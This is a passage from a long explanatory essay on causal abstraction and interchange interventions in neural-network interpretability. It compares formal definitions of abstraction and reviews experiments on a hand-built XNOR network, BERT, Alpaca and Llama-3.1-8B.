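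Holding the background fixed also works more generally, at least for deterministic systems with on-or-off variables. Suppose a touch switches ALML on and the worm moves, while an untouched worm's ALML stays off. Suppose also that a touched worm doesn't move if someone keeps ALML off. The touch must then influence the movement through ALML, because everything else it does, apart from what happens downstream of ALML, is the same in both touched worms. Baumgartner and Casini's preferred test for such an influence also assumes a stable background, so their counterexample calls for an amendment rather than a new theory. The amendment matters in practice because, in the memory research described earlier, different laboratories worked with different animals, so nobody held the background fixed. Holding it fixed is much easier with a trained network, where an experimenter can rerun the same input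 with the same weights.

The remaining difficulty is parts that don't change. Touching the worm's head doesn't change the structure of its neurotransmitters, but signals couldn't pass between neurons without them. Craver and colleagues count such standing conditions as components and place them between the input and the output. But Baumgartner and Casini point out that the input doesn't cause these conditions, so they can't be *causally* between the two. Craver and colleagues could say instead that a component is either causally between the input and the output or a standing condition of the process. But then gravity and a moderate temperature would also be components of the worm's response. They could exclude these by counting only standing conditions inside the worm, but that would bring back the whole entity, which the 2021 account removed from the definition of a phenomenon.

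This part of the reply succeeds. Craver and colleagues suggest that there may be more than one way to lie causally between an input and an output, but they don't describe the other. The simplest repair would be to classify standing conditions as background, as the abductive theory does with the bottom bracket. They would then have to give up their claim that every mechanism has standing conditions among its components. For a neural network, the same repair would make the weights background and leave only activations as candidate components.

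### What each side takes an experiment to show

If a researcher runs all three experiments on one worm under stable conditions and gets positive results, Craver and colleagues would count this as sufficient evidence that ALML's firing is a component, because on their account a component is something that lies causally between the touch and the movement. A negative result would leave the question open. Leuridan would take a successful test of mutual manipulability as evidence that the worm's response and the firing cause each other. Romero would attribute the success to fat-handed interventions, which affect both the response and the firing without any causation between levels.

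On Baumgartner and Casini's view, the three results establish causal facts but do not settle whether the supposed components constitute the response. The researcher would have to keep looking for a cause of the response that leaves all of those components unchanged. Even after many failed attempts, the data would remain compatible with a model without constitution, and the case for preferring a model with constitution would rest on its explanatory power.

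Both sides accept that each intervention tests a causal claim, so they disagree mostly about what to add to the experimental results to show constitution. Causal abstraction avoids fat-handed interventions by intervening separately on a high-level model and on the network, but it then needs its own account of how the two are related.

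## Causal abstraction as a relation between two causal models

Causal abstraction compares two causal models of the same system. The low-level model L is the detailed one, such as a neural network, and the high-level model H is the simpler one, such as a hypothesized algorithm. Two maps connect them. The map τ (tau) turns a state of L, meaning a value for each of its variables, into a state of H. The map ω (omega) turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. The two models agree if, for every intervention i that the comparison covers,

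τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

Here "Run" stands for the state a model reaches when it runs. For the left side, an experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the resulting activations into values for the algorithm's variables. For the right side, the experimenter first translates the intervention, then performs it on the algorithm and runs the algorithm. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, describe these as two ways of moving up "diagonally" from the low level to the high level. Both routes must end in the same state, with the same values for the intermediate variables as well as the output.

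How strict this equation is depends on the maps and the interventions it covers. If we can choose the maps and interventions freely, almost any two models satisfy it. The definitions in the literature therefore form a series, each restricting the choice more than the one before.

### Exact transformation

The most permissive definition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. They wanted to know when two models at different levels of detail make the same predictions about interventions. Their opening example is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Experiments that changed it through diet gave conflicting results, because total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one by raising LDL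 and the other by raising HDL, and have opposite results. A model containing only the total would therefore have to assign two different outcomes to one intervention.

A causal model can sometimes replace many variables with their sum or average. Suppose there are many causes and many effects, and a one-unit increase in any cause adds the same amount to the total of the effects. Then, apart from noise, the average of the effects depends only on the average of the causes. Rubenstein and colleagues show that a model of the two averages is consistent with the detailed model if interventions set all the causes together or all the effects together.

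Their models include random noise, so they compare probability distributions instead of single states. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention on L, translating the resulting distribution with τ gives the distribution that H produces under the corresponding intervention. The map ω has to meet two further conditions:

- Every allowed intervention on H corresponds to at least one allowed intervention on L. This ensures that the interventions in H stand for something that one could do to the detailed system.
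- If one intervention on L extends another by fixing additional variables, the counterpart of the larger intervention must include the counterpart of the smaller one.

Several interventions on L can share a counterpart. Without this, H could hardly be simpler than L.

### Interventions without a counterpart

Each model in this framework has a set of allowed interventions, under which the two models have to agree. One reason to restrict the set is that some interventions can't be carried out in practice. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs, where someone can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch. The only allowed interventions are to remove one bulb, the other, both or neither, so turning a bulb on is excluded.

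The other reason is that a coarse description cannot express some interventions on a detailed one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with an election. The low-level model contains the votes of 99 people, two advertisements that may influence them, and the number of votes in favour. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only each group's total, the advertisements and the winner. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models, but making voter 3 vote in favour has no counterpart in the high-level model, because that model has no variables for individual voters.

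Beckers and Halpern later give a rule for deciding which high-level intervention, if any, corresponds to a low-level one. The two correspond if translating all the low-level states compatible with the low-level intervention, using τ, gives exactly the set of high-level states compatible with the high-level intervention. For example, fixing all 33 votes in a group, with 20 in favour, corresponds to setting the group's total to 20. Fixing only voter 3's vote in favour has no counterpart, because it leaves a total anywhere from 1 to 33, and no high-level intervention leaves exactly those values. Setting the total leaves one possible value, and not setting it leaves all 34, including zero.

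High-level interventions can be ill-defined too. Beckers and colleagues point out that, in the ideal gas law, it isn't clear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant. The set of allowed interventions can exclude such cases. But the two models may differ under any intervention it excludes, so the strength of a claim of abstraction depends on which interventions the set includes.

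### What exact transformation lets through

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation counts far too many differences between models as inessential. They give three examples.

The first depends on the choice of noise. Any two unrelated models, say one of the weather and one of an election, are exact transformations of each other if the only allowed "intervention" is to do nothing and the noise in each model takes one particular value with certainty. Each model then always ends in the same state, so one τ can send every state of the weather to the actual election result, and another can send every election result to the actual weather. Beckers and Halpern respond by defining a uniform transformation, which requires the match to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level noise. They prove this equivalent to a condition without probabilities, which is that a further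 map exists from the exogenous values of L (those set from outside the model) to those of H, such that the equation holds case by case.

In their second example, the trouble comes from choosing ω separately from τ. Two models have the same variables, X1 and X2. In the first model X2 copies X1, and in the second neither variable affects the other. Suppose that an experimenter may set only X1 in the first model, and must set both variables to the same value in the second. Every allowed intervention then ends with X1 equal to X2 in both models. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, with τ as the identity, even though only the first has a causal link. This happens because ω maps "set X1 to 0" in the first model to "set X1 and X2 to 0" in the second, so the experimenter directly sets the value of X2 that the causal link would have produced.

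In the last example, H is a copy of L with an extra switch. When the switch is on, H behaves exactly like L, and when it is off, H behaves arbitrarily. If τ always translates a state of L into a state of H with the switch on, and no allowed intervention acts on the switch, the two models agree. But the states of H with the switch off correspond to nothing in L.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a high-level model remains an exact transformation of the same low-level model under the same τ after the causal relationship between two of its variables is deleted. In interpretability, a hypothesized algorithm is supposed to describe causal links inside the network. Exact transformation is too weak a standard to support such an explanation because, as these examples show, an algorithm can meet it while leaving those links out.

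### From τ-abstraction to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern's τ-abstraction removes these freedoms. H is a τ-abstraction of L if:

- every state of H is the translation of some state of L
- τ determines ω by the rule used for the voters, and the allowed interventions on H are exactly the counterparts of those allowed on L
- a map from the exogenous values of L onto those of H makes the equation hold for every exogenous setting and every allowed intervention

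The first condition rules out the extra switch and the second rules out the copying example. *Neural Causal Abstractions* identifies the map between exogenous values as the main constraint that τ-abstraction adds to exact transformation.

Strong abstraction removes the modeller's choice of which interventions to allow on L. The allowed set must contain every intervention on L that has a counterpart on H, and these counterparts must include every possible intervention on H.

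Some sensible high-level models fail this stricter test. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level variables are an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. If the mass is fixed at some positive value, every combination of energies can still be produced by some velocity and height. By the rule for counterparts, fixing the mass therefore corresponds to making no high-level intervention. But doubling the mass while velocity and height stay the same doubles both energies, so the equation fails. The energies are still a τ-abstraction if every allowed intervention sets all three low-level variables at once.

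A second example uses a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. The high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. The counts therefore cannot be set independently, and some interventions on H have no low-level version.

In both examples, the high-level variables share low-level variables, namely the mass in one and the upper-left quarter of the grid in the other. Constructive abstraction forbids this sharing. It is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has a separate group of low-level variables and takes its value from that group alone. Low-level variables that belong to no high-level variable go into a leftover group. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice, and they conjectured that, under minor technical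 conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples that it classifies as strong but not constructive. These examples show that the conjecture needs some such conditions, but they may not refute it, because Beckers and Halpern never specified which conditions they meant.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no consensus on which definition of abstraction suits which situation. They distinguish upward from downward abstractions. An upward abstraction starts from a specific low-level intervention, such as fixing a particular set of 33 votes, and finds its high-level counterpart. A downward abstraction starts from a high-level question, such as what would happen if someone set a group's total, and finds the low-level variables to intervene on. They argue that many of the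 usual definitions are more fundamentally downward, though they are normally stated in the upward direction.

Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares the results of running two whole models under interventions, while mechanism-level abstraction also requires each function in H to match an identifiable piece of L. This seems closer to what people want from an explanation by parts, but Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples meet the stricter requirement.

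### Replacing mechanisms instead of fixing values

The separate groups in constructive abstraction are a problem for neural networks, because researchers often think that a network spreads one quantity over many units and uses the same units for several quantities. An experimenter who fixes the values of those units overwrites everything they carry. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues remove this limitation by widening the notion of an intervention. Besides hard interventions, they use two kinds, each more general than the one before:

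- A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with another function, which may still depend on other variables.
- An interventional takes the variable's current function and produces a new function from it.

Suppose one low-level variable stores a three-digit number, and the high-level model has a separate variable for each digit. A hard intervention on the number would fix all three digits. An interventional can instead keep the function that computes the number and change only the tens digit of its result, so the other two digits still depend on the input. For example, setting the tens digit to 7 changes 352 to 372 for one input and 419 to 479 for another.

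Interventionals in general are too broad a class for this purpose, because any way of turning one model into another with the same variables counts as one. For example, an interventional can reverse the output of a true-or-false variable. Performing it twice restores the original model, so it does not set the variable to a particular value. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a set of interventionals to behave like hard interventions in two respects. If two of them target different things, their order must not matter, just as it makes no difference whether one sets the tens digit or the units digit first. If they target the same thing, the later one must override the earlier one, just as setting the tens digit to 7 and then to 2 is the same as setting it to 2. A set with this structure is an intervention algebra, and one can treat its members as hard interventions on a new set of variables,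 in this case the digits.

The equation for exact transformation stays the same, except that i can now be an interventional from such an algebra. The generalized definition covers high-level variables that correspond to no particular units, as long as a translation (a one-to-one re-description of the network's variables) gives them variables of their own. Geiger and colleagues also let τ be partial, so some low-level states have no high-level counterpart, whereas Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction requires one for every low-level state.

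### The hand-built network

The thirteen-unit network from the beginning needs no translation, because Geiger and colleagues chose its weights so that the XNOR circuit would be a constructive abstraction of it. H1 and H2 compare the first pair, and H3 and H4 compare the second. The mapping is:

| Circuit variable | Network units | Value of the circuit variable |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | X1 to X4, one each | the same as the unit |
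| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if H1 = H2, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if H3 = H4, otherwise 0 |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is zero or less, otherwise 0 |
| none | K1 to K4 | |

B1 must be mapped to both of its units. H1 is 0 when X1 and X2 are equal, but also when X1 is 0 and X2 is 1, so no function of H1 alone can recover whether they are equal. K3 varies perfectly with B1, but mapping B1 to K3 would violate the equation, because setting K3 to 0 never changes the network's answer, while setting B1 to 1 can change C.

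*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* prints the output weights for K3 and K4 as +0.99, but they should be −0.99. With the printed weights, an input with two mismatched pairs gives Y = 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, so the network's answer is 0 when it should be 1. With −0.99, the sum is −1.98, ReLU turns it into zero, and the answer is 1. *Causal Abstraction* also has minus signs in the corresponding part of its formula for a larger version of the network. The weights can't be −1 either, because an input with exactly one mismatched pair would then give Y = 1 − 1 = 0, and the network's answer would be 1 for every input.

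Now take the base input (1, 0, 0, 0) and set H1 and H2 to zero, their values on the source input (0, 0, 0, 0). Under the mapping, this corresponds to setting B1 to 1.

| | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Base input, no intervention | H1 to H4 = 1, 0, 0, 0; Y = 0.01; answer 0 | B1 = 0, B2 = 1, C = 0 |
| After the intervention | H1 to H4 = 0, 0, 0, 0; Y = 0; answer 1 | B1 = 1, B2 = 1, C = 1 |

Translating the network's final state gives A1 to A4 = 1, 0, 0, 0, with B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1. The circuit reaches the same state when B1 is set to 1, so both sides of the equation agree. This result alone is weak evidence. The source input's answer is also 1, so a network that stored its final answer in H1 and H2 would have given the same output.

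A constructive abstraction requires agreement under all the allowed interventions, and for this network one can check them together. Let s be H1 + H2 and t be H3 + H4. Each sum is 0 when its pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, and the formulas for the later units reduce to

Y = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99·(s + t))

If s and t are both 0, Y is 0. If exactly one of them is 1, Y is 0.01. If both are 1, the expression inside is −1.98 and Y is again 0. The network's answer is therefore 1 exactly when s equals t, just as C is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. This holds whether the values of s and t come from the input or from an intervention, so the four cases cover all 256 combinations of an input with an intervention on one comparison, both or neither.

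Geiger and colleagues used a computer to check their larger network, which handles three shapes and has 81 possible inputs. Taking a single comparison from a source input gives 81², or 6,561, combinations of base and source inputs. Taking both comparisons from separate sources gives 81³, or 531,441. The network's output matched the algorithm's for every combination.

The same authors break every mapping of this kind into three operations. For the small network, the first operation drops K1 to K4 and makes Y depend directly on the first hidden layer. The second merges H1 and H2 into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, and does the same for H3 and H4. The third merges values, so that the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 0 and the pair (0, 0) becomes 1. One can apply these operations to any causal model, but the result won't always be an abstraction. Merging values works here because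 (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect on everything later in the network. It fails for cholesterol because a high total due to LDL affects the body differently from an equally high total due to HDL.

### Which interventions the hand-built example covers

The proof above depends on H1 and H2 taking only values that some input produces, namely (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rule "B1 is 1 if H1 = H2" would also apply to H1 = H2 = 1. If someone sets both units to 1 while the second pair matches, Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network answers 0, but the circuit would have B1 = B2 = 1 and so C = 1.

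Making B1 equal to 1 only if both units are zero would repair this case, but no rule works for all real numbers. Suppose H1 is set to 1,000 and H2 to 0. If the second pair matches, Y is 10 and the answer is 0, as though the first pair differed. If the second pair differs, Y is 8.01 and the answer is again 0, as though the first pair matched. Neither value of B1 fits both results. The circuit is an abstraction of this network only if the mapping leaves such activations untranslated, as Geiger and colleagues' partial maps allow.

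Setting H1 alone to 0 also has no single counterpart, because it acts like setting B1 to 1 on some inputs with a mismatched first pair and does nothing on others. As with voter 3, the intervention controls only part of what makes up the high-level variable. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only interventions that set whole groups.

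The two versions of constructive abstraction treat the four units in the leftover group differently. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, an intervention on K1 corresponds to doing nothing to the circuit, for the same reason as fixing the mass in the energy example. But setting K1 to 1 on the input (0, 0, 0, 0) makes Y 1 and changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, while the circuit's output stays at 1. So their definition, read literally, doesn't count the circuit as a constructive abstraction of this network. Geiger and colleagues' definition does, because K1 belongs to no high-level variable and the definition doesn't allow interventions on it.

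The looser version seems better suited to neural networks, since any useful algorithm will leave out some of the units that carry out its steps. But a true claim of constructive abstraction implies nothing about the effects of intervening on the omitted units, which in this network are the four that compare the two pairs.

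## How interchange interventions test a mapping, and what they have found

Unlike the hand-built network, a trained network comes without a mapping and usually has too many inputs to check one by one. Researchers therefore guess or search for a mapping and test it on a sample of interchange interventions.

### The procedure

To test whether a component Z of a network carries a variable V of a high-level model, an experimenter does the following:

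1. Write down the high-level model and choose the component Z that should carry V.
2. Draw two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run the high-level model on the source and note the value of V. Then run it on the base with V fixed at that value. The output is the prediction.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activations of Z. Then run it on the base with those activations in place of its own.
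5. Check whether the network's output agrees with the prediction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree. For a task with n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ [ H(b; V ← V(s)) = N(b; Z ← Z(s)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of a base b and a source s. H(b; V ← V(s)) is the high-level model's output on the base when V is set to its value on the source, and N(b; Z ← Z(s)) is the patched network's output. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Geiger, Wu and colleagues define the score this way in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), and note that researchers often estimate it from randomly chosen pairs because the number of pairs is enormous.

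The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result. Let the base be (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6). The first two source numbers add up to 9, so the high-level model predicts 9 + 5 = 14. If the component carried something else, and the rest of the network made up the difference, the patched network would give another answer:

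| What the component carries | Output after patching |
|---|---|
| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The first number plus the third | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| The first number plus the second | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |

Accuracy can't distinguish these four networks, because all of them add correctly. In an ordinary run, every internal value comes from the same input, so the values are always consistent with one another. An interchange intervention combines internal values from two inputs, so the result depends on how the network divides the calculation among its parts.

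### Right answers with the wrong structure

A network can get every answer right and still fail the test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give the example of a tiny network for logical "and", which should output "true" only if both inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

- h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
- h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

The output is "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1. This happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum is 1.05, so the network is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h1 carries the first input and h2 carries the second.

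If we patch h1 with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), the high-level model takes a 1 from each, so it predicts "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Each unit also depends slightly on the other input, and the sum exceeds 1 only with both small contributions. There are 32 possible experiments, one for each unit and ordered pair of inputs. The network's output differs from the prediction in six of them, which gives an IIA of 81.25%.

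The network produces each value in this experiment on some input, so the failure can't be due to an arbitrary replacement value, as it could be with zero ablation. But the combination of values can be new. No input to the "and" network gives h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5 together. The test needs new combinations because if some input did produce the whole patched state, the network would give its usual output for that input, and the experiment would add nothing to an ordinary accuracy test.

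*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) points out that agreement on the tested pairs doesn't by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. The untested pairs might disagree. Researchers also often test one variable at a time. Such tests can support several simplified models, each with one intermediate variable, without showing that the full model, with all its variables together, describes the network.

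### Comparing phrases in BERT

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is an early large application of interchange interventions. The task is natural language inference, or deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or neither. The sentences come from templates that combine words like "every" and "no" with negation and adjectives. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

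The high-level model is the tree-shaped algorithm that labels the dataset. It first compares matching words in the two sentences, then the phrases that contain them, and finally the whole sentences. One intermediate variable holds the relation between the two object phrases. For example, "stale bread" implies "bread".

The experimenters trained two networks on the task, and both were almost perfect on their training data. On new examples, BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 88.5% accuracy, while a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, reached only 46.3%. A natural hypothesis is that BERT generalizes better because it has learned something like the tree.

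For each variable in the tree, Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried many candidate locations in BERT, where a location is the vector of activations at one layer and one position in the text. They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran the interchange intervention on all one million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair matched the high-level model's prediction in both directions. At least one swap in the set also had to change the network's output label. Without this condition, a location with no influence on the output could pass on a set of examples where the high-level model predicts no change.

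For almost every variable, they found such a set with a substantial number of examples in BERT, but much smaller sets in the BiLSTM. The best location for the relation between the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. Interchange interventions identified only a few locations for this relation, although probes could decode it from nearly every location tested.

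The results support a partial match between BERT and the tree. But the experimenters identified each set of examples by running the test, so we can't tell from the set whether BERT would follow the algorithm on a new pair of sentences. They also tested each variable in its own simplified model, often with a different location and set of examples, which is weaker evidence for the tree than a single mapping of all its variables would be.

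### Training a network to fit the algorithm

A network that fails the test can be trained to pass it. In interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, the high-level model's output is the correct answer for each patched run, and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to it. Training computes these adjustments through both the base run and the source run. If the training error falls to zero on all pairs, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network. For the "and" network, a single training step raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100%.

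A harder test used images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 means bottom left, and 7 to 9 means bottom right. The test images included digits in positions where they never appeared in training. The high-level model recognizes each digit separately and then looks up the answer. The mapping assigns each digit to the corresponding quarter of an early layer in an image-recognition network.

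| Training method | Correct answers, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Standard, with extra images made by swapping quarters | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training without swaps between different quarters | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

Without swaps between different quarters (last row), the network fits the algorithm almost perfectly on the training images and hardly at all on the test images. An IIA therefore describes a network only on the kind of inputs used to compute it. Most of the improvement over standard training seems to come from training on digits in new positions, since just adding suitable images does nearly as well.

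In a third experiment, on the language inference task, extra training examples gave BERT perfect accuracy but left its IIA very low. Interchange training brought both measures close to 100% when the mapping used the sixth layer or a later one. The two networks gave nearly the same answers but clearly differed in internal structure. The first network may still have used the same algorithm, because the experimenters had fixed the mapping in advance to the position of the first sentence's verb, and the network might have carried the same variable somewhere else.

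### Four ways to compare a price

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the test to Alpaca, a much larger network that nobody had trained for the task. Alpaca is a language model with seven billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. They prompted it to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

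Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary:** check whether the price is above the lower limit, then use the result to decide.
- **Left and right boundary:** check the price against each limit separately, then combine the two results.
- **Midpoint distance:** find the middle of the range, then check whether the price is close enough to it.
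- **Bracket identity:** store the range as a single unit, then check whether the price falls inside it.

Interchange interventions can distinguish these models. Suppose the base input has a price of 5 and a range from 2 to 6, and the source input has a price of 3 and a range from 4 to 8. The source price is below its lower limit, so copying the result of the lower-limit check into the base should change the answer from yes to no. Copying the source's midpoint, 6, should leave the answer at yes, because 5 is within 2 of 6, and 2 is half the width of the base range. Copying the whole range should also leave it at yes, since 5 lies between 4 and 8.

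The mapping could assign a variable to any set of directions in the activations at one layer and position, rather than to particular units. To find the best directions, Wu and colleagues used an extension of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations. They searched seven layers, at the positions from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a baseline, they used a random rotation instead of the learned one.

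| High-level model | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the two boundary models describe Alpaca accurately and the other two do not. The boundary models are compatible because the first is a simplification of the second. An IIA of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, which is possible because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

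A search over rotations could find a match by chance, so the experimenters tested whether the same mapping worked in new settings. They learned a mapping for the range 5.49 to 8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range 2.51 to 5.51, where the best IIA was 0.95, about the same as before. The best score was still 0.83 when they added irrelevant text to the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". They also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Its IIA reached 0.69, about what one would get by always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0 in the new settings.

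The two rejections matter because all four models give the right answer on every input, so checking their answers could not have ruled any of them out. But the experiment rejects the two models only for the locations and mappings it searched. The search didn't cover the earlier positions where the prompt states the range, and Alpaca must take in the range there. The low score for bracket identity therefore suggests that Alpaca doesn't carry the range as a unit at the later positions, where it reads the price and prepares its answer. Wu and colleagues warn that failing to find a structure doesn't prove its absence, because the network might represent a variable in a highly non-linear way that a rotation can't isolate.

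### A common set of tasks

By 2025, researchers had many methods for finding mappings but little basis for comparing them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on two tracks. The first tests how well they find the components and connections that matter most to a task. The second supplies a high-level model and uses interchange interventions to test how well methods locate its variables in a language model's activations.

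One of its tasks is answering multiple-choice questions. A model could solve these by finding the correct option's position and then looking up the letter next to it. If the correct option is second in the base and fourth in the source, copying the position from the source into the base should make the model give the letter of the base's fourth option. A network that carried only the final letter would give the source's letter instead. The experimenter can tell these outcomes apart by using different letters in the two prompts.

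DAS is accurate on such tasks but slow, because it must learn a separate rotation for each candidate location. Chang and colleagues try to shorten the search by recording how the output changes when they swap each high-level variable and each candidate part of the network, then matching variables to parts with similar effects. On the multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, this matching, which learns no rotations, came within 3.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a full DAS search. Using the matches to decide where to run DAS gave accuracy close to the full search in about a twentieth of the time.

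Results like these make mappings easier to find. They provide less evidence about which algorithm a network uses, because every method uses the same high-level model. Stronger evidence requires testing competing hypotheses about the algorithm, as Wu and colleagues did.

### What month is six months after August?

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) do so for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points arranged in a circle. Small networks trained on clock-like arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, also compute with circular representations. These findings suggested that Llama might answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around a circle of twelve months. It might instead treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8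 = 14, and then convert 14 into February.

The experimenters first used DAS to locate three variables at the last position in the prompt: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. They copied values between prompts, such as the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the mapping is right, Llama should then answer December, two months after October. Just before a block of units in layer 18, swaps of the starting month and of the number to add each worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while swaps of the resulting month began to work. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums, so Llama seems to combine the two quantities in layer 18.

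Testing this mapping can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both combine a starting month with a number to produce a month. Feucht and colleagues therefore copied activations from one task to another. If the addition hypothesis is right, the activations for "6+8=" should contain the same 14 as those for the question about August. Copying them into any question about months should then make Llama answer February, and it did so about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly without patching. Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of such swaps gave the predicted result.

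Copying activations in the other direction, from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts, is more telling. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a network that simply moved around a circle of twelve would not distinguish them. But after these swaps, Llama gave different numbers for sums that lead to the same month. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The swap never made a month more likely as the answer. Even for questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. Llama had apparently done the addition and then failed to convert the sum, 30 in this example, into a month.

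These scores are well below 100%, so addition is at best an approximate description. But they are stronger evidence than the same scores within a single task would be, because Feucht and colleagues learned each mapping on one task alone and did not fit it to swaps between tasks. A second result counts against the circle hypothesis. At the last position, probes couldn't reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, well after swaps of the resulting month had started to work.

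Feucht and colleagues then looked for the individual units that do the addition and found 28 in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units in that block. Each responds to the sum in a repeating pattern, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of twelve. Setting these 28 units to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other units in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. The researchers had used swaps to identify what Llama computes at this layer, and they used these ablations to narrow down which units compute it. They leave open how later layers turn 14 into February, the step at which Llama seems to make most of its mistakes.

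## What a mapping adds to mutual manipulability, and what it omits

Causal abstraction requires much more structure than mutual manipulability, but it is not strictly stronger. Small examples show that a part named in a successful mapping can fail Craver's tests. The examples about the thirteen-unit network are new calculations from its formulas. Another example uses a circuit from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger and colleagues, though some of the calculations about it are also new.

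### Half of a pair

The unit H1, which computes ReLU(X1 − X2), passes Craver's original tests, as described earlier, and also the stricter 2021 criterion. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the network answers 1. Changing X2 to 0 raises H1 from 0 to 1 and changes the answer to 0. If an experimenter holds H1 at 0 while changing X2, the answer stays at 1. If the experimenter sets H1 to 1 and leaves X2 alone, the answer becomes 0. The background is the same each time, and H1 takes only values that it has on ordinary inputs.

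Suppose a researcher maps B1, the result of the first comparison, to H1 alone instead of to H1 and H2 together. Let the base be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the source (0, 1, 0, 0). Without an intervention, the network outputs 0 on both inputs. The values in the first pair differ in both inputs, so copying B1 from the source leaves the XNOR circuit's output at 0. In the network, the swap sets H1 to 0, because X1 is smaller than X2 in the source, while H2 keeps its base value of 0. The whole first hidden layer is then zero, as it is when both pairs match, and the network outputs 1.

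Whether the network agrees with the circuit depends only on the first pairs of the two inputs:

| First pair of the source | Base (0, 0) | Base (0, 1) | Base (1, 0) | Base (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | agree | disagree | agree | agree |
| (0, 1) | disagree | agree | disagree | disagree |
| (1, 0) | agree | agree | agree | agree |
| (1, 1) | agree | disagree | agree | agree |

Each cell covers 16 of the 256 combinations of base and source, one for each choice of the two second pairs. The models agree in 11 of the 16 cells, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 68.75%. The same calculation for other places where someone might look for B1 gives:

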